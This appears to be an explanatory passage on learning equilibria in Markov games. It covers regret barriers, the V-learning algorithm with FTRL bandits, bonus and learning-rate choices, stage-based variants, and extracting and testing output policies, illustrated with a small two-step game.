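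This contradicts a remark in a later paper, *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), that sublinear external regret is well established when the opponent's actions are visible. The algorithms that Liu, Wang and Jin survey for that setting compete only with the minimax value.

These barriers are statistical, because the learner lacks information that no amount of computing power would supply. Bai and colleagues had earlier shown a computational barrier, which would not stop a learner with unlimited computing power. In their game, with two states and two actions for each player, a polynomial-time algorithm with sublinear external regret would solve the problem of learning parity with noise. In that problem, one sees random bit strings, each labeled according to whether a secret subset of its bits has an odd sum, and must find the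 subset even though some labels are wrong. The barrier depends on the conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can do this, which cryptographers have also used to build encryption schemes.

A learner can face the computational barrier without the statistical one. Liu, Wang and Jin consider an opponent that reveals its whole policy after each episode.

| What the learner sees of the opponent | Regret against the best fixed Markov policy |
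|---|---|
| Nothing | At least of order min(√(2^H K), K) in the worst case (Tian and colleagues) |
| Its actions | At least of order min(K, 2^H) in the worst case (Liu, Wang and Jin) |
| Its policy, after each episode | Of order √K, but not in polynomial time (Liu, Wang and Jin) |

The hardness result in the last row holds even if the learner knows the transition probabilities and the opponent picks from a small, known set of Markov policies. It assumes that randomised algorithms cannot solve every problem in NP in polynomial time, which most complexity theorists believe.

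The computational barrier also rules out the obvious efficient design for self-play, in which two players each run an algorithm with low external regret and then mix their past policies. V-learning reaches an equilibrium in a different way.

### Is the minimax value too low a bar?

Tian and colleagues use Nash-value regret because of the impossibility results. However, a learner can have zero Nash-value regret and still miss easy gains. Liu, Wang and Jin illustrate this with rock-paper-scissors, against an opponent who plays rock for the first half of the games and paper for the second. A player who randomises evenly earns 0 on average, so its Nash-value regret is zero, although it could have won a large share of the games. The same happens in the first row of the table above, where randomising evenly gives up 5/16 per episode. With several opponents, regret is measured against the reward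 that player 1 could secure if all the others colluded against it, which can be lower than its reward in a Nash equilibrium.

Tian and colleagues reply that their algorithm does better than its bound against weak opponents. Their argument applies when the opponent's mistakes let the equilibrium policy earn more than the minimax value by a fixed margin. But some mistakes do not increase what that policy earns. In the two-step game, randomising evenly earns 1/4 whatever player 2 does, so the argument does not cover an opponent who always plays 0.

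Empirical Nash-value regret partly answers the objection. Against an opponent with a fixed policy, it equals external regret, so a learner with a sublinear bound must eventually earn about as much per game as a best response. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the benchmark assumes an opponent who can choose only rock or paper. Player 1 can play paper with probability 2/3 and scissors with probability 1/3, which earns 1/3 against either. The benchmark is therefore 1/3 per game, compared with 0 for the minimax value and 1/2 for the best fixed action, paper.

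The weakness is that the minimum over past episodes ignores how often the opponent used each mix. If the opponent plays scissors in one game out of a million, all three signs are available and the benchmark drops to 0, although the best fixed action still earns almost 1/2. Learners that cannot see the opponent's actions can achieve sublinear regret against both weaker benchmarks, but the best known rate for the empirical version, √K against any opponent, requires exponential computation.

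All three benchmarks also take the opponent's policies as given, even if those policies were reactions to the learner. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) concerns policy regret, which compares the learner's reward with what a fixed policy would have earned if the learner had used it from the beginning and the opponent had responded to it. No learner can guarantee low policy regret against an opponent with a long memory. Such an opponent can identify the policy the learner is most likely to start with and, if the learner does start with it, keep rewards low in every later episode. External regret could then be small, because no policy does well against that opponent any more, even though starting with a different policy would have led to much higher rewards.

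### Rational and convergent learners

An older approach sets goals for a learner's behaviour in two favourable situations. Bowling and Veloso (2001), in *Rational and Convergent Learning in Stochastic Games*, call a learner rational if it converges to a best response whenever its opponent settles on a stationary policy, and convergent if the players converge to a Nash equilibrium when they all use it. They found that existing algorithms did not have both properties.

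Own-action Q-learning is rational but not convergent, because two copies of it can cycle. Minimax-Q converges to an equilibrium policy and keeps playing it however badly the opponent plays, so Wei and colleagues classify it as not rational. Against a player 2 who always plays 0, minimax-Q would keep earning 1/4 per episode, while a rational learner's reward per episode would approach 9/16.

Bowling and Veloso proposed WoLF ("Win or Learn Fast"), which changes the policy in small steps while winning and larger steps while losing. In the repeated game at G, this can turn the circling into a spiral towards even randomisation. They proved that their algorithm was rational, but had only experimental evidence that it converged in stochastic games. In *Multiagent learning using a variable learning rate* (2002), they proved convergence in self-play for a restricted class of repeated matrix games.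 Later researchers proved rationality and convergence for other algorithms in zero-sum stochastic games, at first without any bound on how long convergence takes.

Wei and colleagues illustrate the appeal of having both properties with a market whose operator can recommend a trading algorithm but not impose it. If every trader adopts the algorithm, the market reaches an equilibrium. If the others keep to fixed strategies, a trader who adopts it still ends up with a best response. But neither property gives a guarantee to a trader whose rivals keep changing their strategies, or limits what a trader loses before the algorithm converges, so a trader in either situation needs a regret bound.

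## Training with V-learning

V-learning stores one value for each state and step and uses an adversarial bandit algorithm to choose actions. Bai and colleagues introduced it in 2020 as Nash V-learning, a method for two-player zero-sum games, in the same paper as optimistic Nash Q-learning. Their pseudocode has the player observe the opponent's action, but that action appears only in the reward, which the player sees anyway, so the method already worked with hidden actions. Jin and colleagues then separated the value update from the bandit algorithm and showed that any bandit algorithm with a certain kind of regret bound works. Their version is a single-agent method, and in a game every player runs its own copy. It improves on Q-learning only when there are several players.

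### The algorithm line by line

For each state s and step h, a player keeps a running average Ṽₕ(s), a stored value Vₕ(s), a visit counter and a probability for each action. At the start, it sets Vₕ(s) to H + 1 − h, the counter to 0 and all action probabilities to 1/A. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so H + 1 − h is the most that anyone can earn from step h to the end of the episode. The player also starts a separate bandit algorithm for every state and step. When it reaches state s at step h, it does the following:

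1. It draws an action a from its current probabilities at s and h, and observes the reward r and the next state s′.
2. It adds 1 to the counter for s and h. Call the new count t.
3. It updates the running average, Ṽₕ(s) ← (1 − αₜ) Ṽₕ(s) + αₜ (r + Vₕ₊₁(s′) + βₜ), where αₜ = (H + 1)/(H + t) and βₜ is a bonus.
4. It truncates the result, Vₕ(s) ← min(H + 1 − h, Ṽₕ(s)).
5. It passes the action a and the loss (H − r − Vₕ₊₁(s′))/H to the bandit algorithm for s and h, which returns new action probabilities.

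The value after step H is zero. The loss lies between 0 and 1 and is low when the reward and the next state's value are high. The pseudocode in Jin and colleagues gives the loss correctly, but the accompanying text misprints the sign of the next state's value.

In a zero-sum game, player 2's reward would be −r, which lies outside the allowed range, so the paper uses 1 − r. Adding 1 at each step leaves the equilibria unchanged.

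V-learning keeps the running average Ṽ separate from the stored value so that step 4 never changes Ṽ, which therefore remains an exact weighted sum of past targets. The proof relies on this property. Bai and colleagues' original version truncated the running average itself.

### Why a bandit algorithm chooses the actions

V-learning does not store a value for each action, so the player cannot pick the action with the highest value as in Q-learning. The player chooses actions with an adversarial bandit algorithm, because the expected loss of an action at s changes with the opponent's play at s and with the stored values at the next step.

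The losses at s are fixed before the player draws its action, as the regret bounds for these algorithms require. Each player sets its probabilities at s before the draw, and no player updates the values of step h + 1 until play has moved on from step h. The player sees only a noisy version of the expected loss, with noise from the opponent's draw and the random next state. This noise averages out, and the bandit bounds allow for it.

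The regret bound of a bandit algorithm does not depend on the opponent's number of actions, because to player 1 the opponent is only a source of changing losses. This is how V-learning avoids the product AB in the number of episodes it needs.

### Why recent visits weigh more

After t visits, the running average is a weighted sum of the t targets. The target from visit i has weight αᵢ × (1 − αᵢ₊₁) × … × (1 − αₜ). With H = 2 and the same rates as in optimistic Nash Q-learning (1, 3/4 and 3/5), the weights after three visits are 1 × 1/4 × 2/5 = 1/10, 3/4 × 2/5 = 3/10 and 3/5. The first rate is always 1, so the starting value of the running average has no effect.

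A longer horizon puts more weight on recent visits. When H = 2, the second half of the visits gets about seven-eighths of the weight, and when H = 10, the last tenth alone gets about two-thirds.

Early targets should get little weight because they contain the next step's early values, which start at the maximum and are far too high. With a plain average, which uses a rate of 1/t, the first target would have weight 1 after one visit, 1/2 after two, and so on. Over 10,000 visits, these weights add up to about 9.8, so one bad early target would distort many later estimates. The values of step h then feed into step h − 1, where the same thing would happen. With V-learning's rates, the weights that a single target ever receives add up to exactly 1 + 1/H. An error can grow by that factor at each step, but its growth over all H steps is at most (1 + 1/H)^H, which is less than e, about 2.72.

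If the learning rate falls too fast, the logged values come down at the last steps of the episode but stay high at the first ones. If it doesn't fall enough, the values keep jumping however long training runs. With a constant rate of 1/2, for example, the latest target always makes up half of the estimate. V-learning's own rates also give less weight to older targets, which makes the noise in the average about √H times larger than in a plain average of the same visits.

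### Three visits to one state

The two-step game shows how the parts work together. Player 1 starts with a stored value of 2 at X and 1 at both G and B. The bonus is zero for now, to keep the arithmetic easy to follow.

The bandit algorithm is follow-the-regularised-leader (FTRL), the one for which Jin and colleagues prove their bounds. It chooses the probabilities that minimise the estimated loss so far plus a penalty for departing from even randomisation. With the penalty they use, this is the exponential-weights rule from EXP3 with weighted losses. The player keeps a weighted average L(a) of the estimated losses of each action:

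ℓ̂(a) = loss/(π(a) + γₜ) for the chosen action, and 0 for the others

L(a) ← (1 − αₜ) L(a) + αₜ ℓ̂(a)

π(a) is then proportional to exp(−(ηₜ/αₜ) L(a))

Here ηₜ = γₜ = √(H ln A/(At)), which is about 0.83, 0.59 and 0.48 for the first three visits.

Suppose that in the first episode, player 1 plays 0 at X, reaches G and receives a reward there, so G's value stays at 1. In the second episode, it plays 1, reaches B and receives no reward, so B's value drops to 0. In the third, it plays 0 and reaches B again.

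| Visit to X | Action | Next state and its value | Loss | Rate | Value of X afterwards | Probability of 0 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | G, 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 1 | B, 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0 | B, 0 | 1 | 3/5 | 2/5 | 0.40 |

In the third visit, the estimated loss of action 0 is 1/(0.54 + 0.48), or about 0.98. L(0) rises from 0.09 to 2/5 × 0.09 + 3/5 × 0.98 = 0.62, and L(1) falls from 0.32 to 2/5 × 0.32 = 0.13. Each action's probability is proportional to exp(−0.80 × L), where 0.80 is 0.48/0.6, so the probability of action 0 falls from 0.54 to 1/(1 + exp(0.80 × 0.49)), about 0.40.

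The final value of X is 1/10 × 1 + 3/10 × 1 + 3/5 × 0 = 2/5. A plain average would give 2/3, because the first two targets contain uncorrected starting values. The minimax value is 1/4.

This run also shows why the algorithm needs a bonus. Without one, if player 1 had received no reward on its first visit to G, G's estimated value would have fallen immediately to 0, even though its true value is 1/2. The bandit algorithm at X would then have treated reaching G as no better than reaching B because of one unlucky draw. In this game the players would still reach G often enough to correct the mistake, but in a game where they can avoid a state, they might not return to it for a long time.

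### Why the stored value is an upper bound

The central result about V-learning's training phase, proved by Jin and colleagues, is that with high probability the stored value Vₕ(s) is always at least what the player could earn from s by best responding to the others' past play. This means the best response when the others pick one of the past visits to s at random, using the weights above, and play as they did then. At each later step, they make a similar draw among the visits that came before the episode they picked. The policy that the players extract after training has this form.

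The proof works backwards from the last step. Write wᵢ for the weight of visit i after t visits, and rᵢ and s′ᵢ for the reward and next state on that visit. The running average is

Ṽₕ(s) = Σᵢ wᵢ (rᵢ + Vₕ₊₁(s′ᵢ) + βᵢ)

where each next-state value is the one stored at the time of the visit.

The proof first uses concentration to replace the sampled rewards and next states with their expected values under the policies used on each visit. The player never computes these expected values. Each target is at most H and the squared weights sum to at most 2H/t, so the error from this replacement is of order √(H³ι/t), where ι is a logarithmic factor. The usual concentration bounds apply because the player computes each next-state value before the visit that uses it.

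The proof next compares the weighted sum of expected targets, which is what the player achieved on average, with what the best single action would have achieved against the same opponents' play. The bandit algorithm's regret bound guarantees that the shortfall is at most H × ξ, where ξ is the bound for losses between 0 and 1. The factor H undoes the division by H in the loss.

The bonus is chosen so that Σᵢ wᵢ βᵢ is at least the sum of the two errors. Ṽₕ(s) is then at least the average target of the best single action.

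Induction over the steps completes the argument. By the induction hypothesis, the values at step h + 1 are upper bounds on what a best response could earn from there. So Ṽₕ(s) is at least the value of choosing the best action now and then responding optimally, even for a responder who learns which past visit the others drew. A real responder does not know this and can do no better. The truncated value is still an upper bound because nobody can earn more than H + 1 − h. A state without any visits keeps its starting value, which is also an upper bound.

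The regret in the second step must be weighted because the value is a weighted average, so low average regret is not enough. For example, with H = 10, a bandit algorithm that matches the best action on the first 90% of visits and then loses 0.5 per visit on the last 10% has an average regret of only 0.05. Its weighted regret is about 0.34, because those last visits carry about two-thirds of the weight. On the scale of the values, that is a shortfall of 3.4 out of a possible 10, which a bonus designed for 0.05 would not cover. The bound must also hold with high probability for every number of visits, since the number of visits to a given state is not known in advance.

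The bound applies to a mixture of past play, so it gives little information about the opponent's current policy. If the opponent has just started to make a mistake, a best response to its current policy could earn more than the stored value. The lower estimate appears only in the proof, which defines a second set of values by subtracting the bonus instead of adding it. The gap between the two sets leads to a bound of about H⁵SA/ε² episodes for finding an ε-approximate equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games.

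### Choosing the bandit algorithm

FTRL is the default because its weighted regret bound is known. With the settings above, the weighted regret after t visits is at most 10√(HA log(A/δ)/t), where δ is the probability that the bound fails. Jin and colleagues derived this bound themselves because they found no good reference that combined changing step sizes, weighted regret and a high-probability bound.

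The learning rate η has the largest effect of any setting. The regret bound has one term proportional to 1/η and another proportional to η, so a rate that is too small or too large makes the bound worse. The original version by Bai and colleagues used √(ln A/(At)), without the factor H. That is too small when the weights favour recent visits, because a bandit algorithm that learns mainly from the last 1/H of its data must adapt faster. The slower rate led to a larger bonus, of order √(H⁴Aι/t) instead of √(H³Aι/t), and to a bound on the number of episodes that scales with H⁶ instead of H⁵.

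If the rate is too small, the logged action probabilities stay close to 1/A even though the loss averages L(a) differ by a steady margin. If the rate is too large, the probabilities go to 0 or 1 and then flip, and the stored values swing with them. The player is then almost greedy, so an opponent can exploit it as it would a player who acts greedily on a table of its own actions.

The term γ in the loss estimate is called implicit exploration. Without it, as in basic EXP3, a loss of 1 on an action with probability 0.001 gives an estimate of 1,000, and one such draw can push the action's probability to almost zero. With γ = 0.01, the estimate is about 91. Adding γ makes the estimates slightly too low on average. The FTRL bound requires η to be at most 2γ. If γ is left out, the log has occasional spikes in L(a), followed by long stretches in which the player never tries that action.

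V-learning also works with other bandit algorithms. According to Jin and colleagues, Mao and Başar used stabilised online mirror descent, which computes the new probabilities from the previous ones and the latest loss, whereas FTRL recomputes them from all past losses. Their bound for finding a coarse correlated equilibrium has H⁶ instead of the H⁵ for FTRL, so there is no theoretical reason to prefer their method. Finding a correlated equilibrium requires a bandit algorithm with low swap regret, meaning the player can gain little by consistently replacing one of its actions with another.

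The incremental update needs a bandit algorithm with a weighted regret bound. If the algorithm has only an ordinary regret bound, training will still run and the values may look normal, but the argument for the upper bound no longer applies. The player cannot check its regret from its own log, since it never sees what the other actions would have earned. In self-play on a simulator, the designer can compute the expected target of every action from all the players' policies and calculate the weighted regret directly.

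### Setting the bonus

With FTRL, the bonus is βₜ = c√(H³Aι/t), where ι = log(HSAK/δ), S counts the whole state space and c is a constant that the theorem does not specify. The constant matters a great deal in practice. In the two-step game with 10,000 episodes and δ = 0.01, ι is about 16.3 and the bonus on the first visit is about 16c, while no value in the game can exceed 2.

Suppose c = 1, the players reach G and B equally often, and player 1 receives a reward on half of its visits to G. With the weights above, the average of the past bonuses is about 1.2 times the latest one. B's value stays at its starting value of 1 for about the first 380 visits, and G's value stays there for about 1,500. While both values are 1, the loss at X is always 1/2, so the bandit algorithm there learns nothing useful. The bandit algorithm at G learns meanwhile, because it receives the rewards directly. Learning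 therefore spreads from the end of the episode to the beginning. After 10,000 episodes, the stored value of X is still about 0.77, roughly three times its minimax value.

The proof would require a larger c, of about 10, because its regret bound contains a factor of 10. With c = 10, G's value would not change until about 150,000 visits, and after 10,000 episodes every stored value in the game would still equal its initial value.

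A bonus that is too large is therefore easy to recognise, because the stored values stay at exactly H + 1 − h while the visit counters keep rising. Before training, the designer can estimate how many visits are needed by finding the t at which βₜ falls below about half of H + 1 − h.

A bonus that is too small is harder to spot. The values fall quickly after a few visits, as G's value would have done after one visit without a reward in the example with no bonus. Sometimes a state's low value and a visit counter that has almost stopped rising show that the players gave up on it too early, but often the log makes training look more successful than it is.

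In self-play, the sum of the two players' stored values at the start state can measure progress, but only if the bonus is large enough to make those values upper bounds. If player 2's reward is 1 − r, the two values add up to H plus a surplus, and by the upper-bound result the surplus is at least as large as the duality gap of the mixture of past policies. With no bonus, the surplus shrinks to zero whatever the players do, because their rewards add up to 1 at every step. Two players who never leave a bad pair of policies would then appear to have reached an exact equilibrium. A direct test of the bonus is to freeze the extracted policy and train a challenger against it. If the challenger earns clearly more than the stored value at the start state, the bonus was too small.

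### Incremental updates or stages

The weighted regret and the custom bandit analysis are needed because the incremental update changes the value on every visit. *On Improving Model-Free Algorithms for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Yang and colleagues, 2021) avoids both by dividing the visits to each state at each step into stages. The first stage has H visits, and each later stage is 1 + 1/H times as long as the one before, rounded down. With H = 2, the stages have 2, 3, 4, 6, 9, 13 visits and so on.

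During a stage, the stored value stays fixed while the player adds up its rewards and the next states' values. At the end of the stage, the player sets the value to the sum of the average reward, the average next value and a bonus of 6√(H²Aι/n), where n is the length of the stage, and truncates the result as before. It then discards the running sums and resets the bandit algorithm to choose actions uniformly at random. All visits in a stage have the same weight, so the proof needs only a bound on ordinary average regret. Any standard adversarial bandit algorithm with a high-probability regret bound works, and Mao and colleagues use EXP3 with implicit exploration.

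The latest complete stage contains about 1/(H + 1) of all visits so far, so the stage bonus is of the same order as √(H³Aι/t), and the stage-based and incremental versions have the same bound on the number of episodes up to constants and logarithms. Both discount roughly the same share of past visits, but the incremental version does so gradually.

Mao and colleagues argue that the weights in the incremental version are awkward because they change with every visit and cannot be computed in advance. This is a fair complaint about the proof, but the implementation is easy because only the scale of the weights changes, while the ratio between the weights of any two visits stays the same. With H = 2, the visits have relative weights 1, 3, 6, 10 and so on, regardless of the total number of visits. FTRL can use these fixed numbers, and the running average L(a) applies them without storing them.

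Stages also bring settings of their own:

- **First stage.** If the first stage is shorter than H, the stages never grow. With H = 10 and a first stage of 9 visits, the next would have 9.9, which rounds down to 9 again. The bonus then never shrinks, and the values stay at the maximum forever.
- **Growth factor.** The values computed from one stage serve for the whole of the next, so a growth factor of 2 lets an error double at every step. With H = 10, it could grow by a factor of 1,024, compared with about 2.6 for a factor of 1.1. In the log, the values at the first steps of the episode would come down far more slowly than those at the last.
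- **Bonus constant.** With the constant of 6 in the two-step game, G's value would need a single stage of more than 20,000 visits before it moved. After 10,000 visits to X, the last complete stage has only 2,398, so again no value in the game would move.

When the stage version is training correctly, its logged values decrease in steps instead of smoothly, and its action probabilities return to 1/A at the start of each stage. The current policy just after a reset therefore doesn't show what the player has learned.

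Mao and colleagues tested the stage version on two small games, GoodState and BoxPushing, and averaged the results over 20 runs. This version collected more reward than independent Q-learners that acted greedily. The policies used during training also converged, although the theorem covers only the extracted policy. The experiments did not measure how much a player could gain by deviating, so they do not test the equilibrium guarantee.

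A later variant sets the stage lengths from data. *Exploiting Aggregate Feedback for Decentralized Equilibrium Learning in Markov Games* (Mu, Chen and Jia, 2026) considers games in which a player's immediate reward depends on its own action and on a total, such as the electricity demand of all users. Each player sees the total after every step and knows its own reward function, so it can work out what each of its actions would have earned immediately. This is more than a player knows in the hidden-action setting. However, the player still does not know which states its other actions would have led to, so it has to estimate the value of the next state from the chosen action alone.

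When the total fluctuates a lot, their algorithm lengthens the next stage by a factor of 1 + 1/H. When it is steady, the factor can be as low as 1 + 1/(2H), so the values are updated more often. Each stage is also at least one visit longer than the last, which avoids the problem of stages that never grow. The bonus is smaller when the player predicted its own immediate losses well during the stage. Mu and colleagues prove that their bound for each stage is strictly tighter than the one for a standard bandit algorithm once the stage is long enough, but the worst-case order is the same. In their simulations of an electricity market, players had less to gain by deviating from the learned policies than from those of the earlier stage-based method.

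For a first implementation with hidden actions, the incremental version with FTRL is a reasonable default because it uses every visit and needs no schedule. The stage version is safer for trying a different bandit algorithm, since the algorithm then needs only an ordinary regret bound. Some recent methods combine the two ideas. For example, Epoch V-learning, which Liu and colleagues designed for opponents who may do anything, starts a new bandit algorithm each epoch.

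## Extracting a policy to play and testing it

When training stops, each player holds a stored value and a set of current action probabilities for every state and step. V-learning's guarantees do not cover playing those current probabilities. The bandit algorithm's regret bound applies to a weighted average over past visits, and the current probabilities can be some way from equilibrium even when that average is good. In the three-visit run above, player 1 ended up playing 0 at X with probability 0.40. If it kept that probability and randomised evenly at G, an opponent who always played 0 at X would hold it to 0.45 × 1/2 = 0.225, below the minimax value of 1/4.

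Bai and colleagues point out that accurate value estimates are not enough to give a player a good policy. A good policy in a single-agent problem only has to achieve close to the best value, but in a game it has to do so against an opponent who is trying to exploit it. Their optimistic Nash Q-learning can estimate the minimax value closely even if none of the policies it used in training is near an equilibrium. They therefore added a procedure that builds a "certified policy" from the whole training record, and V-learning uses the same idea. Some later methods, such as Zhang's, do not need this procedure because they bound the duality gap of the policies the players are currently using.

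### Drawing from past episodes

To play the output policy of V-learning, a player does the following in each new episode:

1. It draws a number k uniformly from 1 to K, the number of training episodes.
2. At step h, it observes the state s and finds the t visits it made to s at step h before episode k. It draws one of them, using the weights that the learning rates give to t visits.
3. It sets k to the episode of that visit and draws its action from the probabilities it used at s on that visit.
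4. It keeps the new k and repeats steps 2 and 3 in the next state.

Each draw is from visits before the current episode k, so k decreases at every step. The published pseudocode does not cover the case where s had no visits before episode k, but any action will do, because the bound in the proof already includes the largest possible loss there.

This example extends the run from the last section. Suppose that player 1 played 0 on its first visit to G. In a fourth episode, it plays 1 at X and reaches G again, and two more episodes follow, so K = 6. In the table, player 1 starts by drawing k = 6.

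| Training episode | Probability of 0 at X | Weight at X | State reached | Probability of 0 there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1/35 | G | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 3/35 | B | no effect |
| 3 | 0.54 | 6/35 | B | no effect |
| 4 | 0.40 | 10/35 | G | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 15/35 | not needed | not needed |

Suppose player 1 draws episode 5 at X, which happens with probability 3/7. It plays 0 with probability 0.50, and the game moves to G. Before episode 5, player 1 had visited G in episodes 1 and 4, which now have weights 1/4 and 3/4. If it draws episode 4, it plays 0 with probability 0.42. If player 1 had drawn episode 3 at X instead, only the visit to G in episode 1 would have counted, and player 1 would have randomised evenly at G.

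The draws mirror how V-learning computed its values. In episode 5, the target for X contained G's stored value at that time, which was a weighted average of the targets from episodes 1 and 4. Without the bonus, the stored value of the start state is therefore a noisy estimate of the output policy's return, as Jin and colleagues note. In the stage-based version, Mao and colleagues replace the weighted draw with a uniform draw from the visits in the last complete stage.

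This policy needs only the player's own record and the current state, unlike the final policy of optimistic Nash Q-learning. In a two-player zero-sum game, the players draw independently. With more players, they need a shared random seed.

### How many episodes it takes

Jin and colleagues prove that if both players of a zero-sum game run V-learning with FTRL, then with high probability their output policies have a duality gap of at most order √(H⁵SAι/K). Here S is the total number of states, A is the larger of the two players' action counts, and ι is the logarithmic factor from the bonus. On the order of H⁵SA/ε² episodes are therefore enough, up to logarithms, to find an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium. Any algorithm needs at least order H³SA/ε² episodes.

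The proof has a short form in zero-sum games because the two players' problems mirror each other. Player 2's reward is again 1 − r, so the two players' rewards add up to H over an episode. Let U₁ be what player 1 could earn with a best response to player 2's output policy, and U₂ the reverse. When player 2 earns U₂, player 1 is left with H − U₂, so

duality gap = U₁ − (H − U₂) = U₁ + U₂ − H

The values stored during training give upper bounds on both terms. The stored value of the start state at the beginning of episode k is at least what the player could earn against an opponent whose draws start from that k. The opponent picks k at random and keeps it secret, so U₁ is at most the average of player 1's stored values over all K episodes, and likewise for U₂. The duality gap is therefore at most the average over episodes of the excess, which is the sum of the two stored values minus H.

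We still need to show that the excess shrinks. At any state and step, both players have made the same visits and give them the same weights. Their rewards on each visit add up to 1, so the rewards cancel, leaving a weighted average of the excesses at the next states plus the two players' bonuses. As with the errors in early targets, the learning rates keep the growth of the excess over all H steps below a factor of e.

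The total excess over all K episodes is roughly the sum of all the bonuses, plus a small term for first visits. The bonus on the n-th visit to a state is of order √(H³Aι/n), and over N visits the bonuses sum to about 2√(H³AιN). At each step, K visits are spread over at most S states, and the sum is largest when they are spread evenly. This gives order √(H³AιSK) per step and √(H⁵SAιK) for all H steps. Dividing by K gives the bound. Jin and colleagues give this symmetric argument for a variant of the algorithm, described below. For ordinary V-learning they use the lower estimates mentioned earlier, which also work in games that are not zero-sum.

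The upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of H². One factor of H comes from the learning rate, as it does in ordinary Q-learning. Jin and colleagues think a sharper regret bound for the bandit algorithm could remove the other.

In the two-step game, H is 2, S is 3 and A is 2. For ε = 0.1 and without constants and logarithms, the upper bound is 32 × 3 × 2/0.01 = 19,200 episodes and the lower bound is 8 × 3 × 2/0.01 = 4,800. The bound for optimistic Nash Q-learning has an extra factor B, which makes it 38,400. An error of 0.1 is not very demanding here, since the worst pair of policies has a duality gap of 1/2. With a failure probability of 0.01, the logarithmic factor ι is about 20, which raises the upper bound from 19,200 to about 380,000 episodes before any constant.

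### The price of the output

To play the output policy, a player must store its own action probabilities from all of training. Jin and colleagues put the storage at order HSAK numbers per player. For a game with H = 10, S = 100, A = 10 and ε = 1, a tenth of the largest possible reward, the bound gives K = 10⁸ episodes. Storing the full table after each one would take 10¹² numbers, or 8 terabytes. Only the probabilities at the H visited states change in each episode, so an implementation can store just those, which takes HAK numbers, or 80 gigabytes. A Markov policy for the same game would take 80 kilobytes.

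The output policy also depends on history, because each state a player passes through narrows down the visits it can draw from next and so affects its later actions. Listing the simpler policies that the player is mixing is not practical. *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* (2023) gives an upper bound of K^(KHS+1) on their number. This count follows from fixing every random draw in advance. There is one draw for each combination of episode, step and state, plus one for the initial k, and each has at most K outcomes. For the six episodes above, the bound is 6³⁷, or about 6 × 10²⁸.

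Certifying the policy also gives no guarantee about the rewards players receive during training. Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026) stress in *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* that V-learning has no regret guarantee for the policies the players use while learning.

### Monotonic V-learning

In two-player zero-sum games, a small change to the algorithm gives each player a Markov policy instead. Monotonic V-learning, also from Jin and colleagues, replaces the truncation step with

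Vₕ(s) ← min(H + 1 − h, Ṽₕ(s), Vₕ(s))

so the stored value can fall but never rise. All Nash equilibria of a zero-sum game have the same value, and the stored values stay above it with high probability, so a lower stored value is always a more accurate one.

In the run above, the target for X in the fourth episode is 0 + 1 = 1 and the learning rate is 1/2, so the running average rises from 2/5 to 7/10. Ordinary V-learning stores 7/10, while monotonic V-learning keeps 2/5.

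After training, each player averages its past action probabilities separately at every state and step, with the usual weights, and plays the averages. Each player must stop averaging at the visit on which the other player's stored value last fell. At X, player 1's stored value last fell on the third visit, so it limits what player 1 can earn against the probabilities that player 2 used on the first three visits, and player 2 must average over those three. If player 2's stored value also last fell on the third visit, player 1 plays 0 at X with probability 1/10 × 0.50 + 3/10 × 0.42 + 3/5 × 0.54, which is about 0.50. Under its last policy in training, that probability would have been 0.40.

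Neither player can see when the other's value last fell, so at the end they have to exchange one visit number for every state and step. For this reason, Jin and colleagues do not call the method fully decentralised. The exchange is easy if both players train on one simulator, but players who cannot communicate cannot use the method.

The monotonic update lets a player forget which episode it drew. The stored value at step h is built from older stored values at step h + 1. Because stored values never increase, each of these is at least as large as the final value at step h + 1, which is at least what a best response could earn from that step against the final averaged policy. The stored value at step h is therefore also an upper bound on what a best response could earn from step h against that policy. If values could rise, an older value might be below the final one, and the argument would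 fail.

The number of episodes needed is of the same order as before. If the bonus is large enough, the sum of the final stored values at the start state, minus H, again bounds the duality gap, this time of the two averaged policies.

### Testing a frozen policy

The bound on the duality gap is usually far too loose to show how good a trained policy is, so the policy needs to be tested. The designer freezes one player's policy and looks for the other player's best response, then swaps the roles. The duality gap is the two responders' total reward minus H, so the designer does not need to know the minimax value.

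Finding the best response to a Markov policy is a standard single-agent problem. If the designer knows the rewards and transition probabilities, one backward pass through the steps solves it exactly. Suppose player 1 plays 0 with probability 0.40 at X and 0.42 at G. At G, player 2 should play 0, because the actions then match only 42% of the time, and player 1 earns 1/4 + 0.42/2 = 0.46. At X, player 2 should also play 0, and the game moves to G with probability 1/4 + 0.40/2 = 0.45. Player 1 therefore earns 0.45 × 0.46, or about 0.21, which is about 0.04 less than the minimax value. A designer who does not know the rules can train a challenger with Q-learning, as Littman did.

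The resampled policy is harder to test because the responder cannot see k. In the earlier example, player 1 draws, with equal probability, a policy that always plays 0 or one that always plays 1. If player 2 plays 0 at X and the game moves to G, the chance that player 1 is using the first policy rises to 3/4, so player 2 should play 1 at G. If player 2 had played 1 at X, it should play 0 at G. Its best action at G depends on its action at X, so a responder that looks only at the current state may miss the best response. In a longer game, the responder would have to keep track of everything it had seen.

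The result also depends on what the responder can see. As calculated earlier, a player 2 who sees only the states can hold player 1 to 3/16. If player 2 also sees player 1's action at X, it knows which policy player 1 drew and can hold player 1 to 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8. The best responses in Jin and colleagues may use all past states and actions, so 1/8 is the number to compare with their bound.

Finding a best response to a fixed opponent may be intractable in general. Bai and colleagues show that if the opponent's policy can depend on history in any way, the task is as hard as learning parity with noise, the problem behind their regret barrier. This is a worst-case result over all history-dependent policies, and it does not show that the output of V-learning is that hard to exploit.

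A designer who has the training log can instead bound the exploitability from above and below. Letting the responder see k after each draw gives the upper bound. The state and k then describe the situation completely, so a backward pass over at most HSK combinations computes this better-informed opponent's exact best response. The theorem's guarantee also covers this upper bound, because the proof already allows for such an opponent. Training a responder that has memory but does not see k gives the lower bound.

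### Published measurements

A trained responder may earn a low reward only because it trained badly. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Finding Non-Exploitable Strategies* (Ding, Su and colleagues, 2022) includes a check for this in its tests. The paper's methods, Nash DQN and a variant that trains against an exploiter, are neural-network versions of minimax-style learning over joint actions. They therefore use the opponent's actions, but the test would work for any method.

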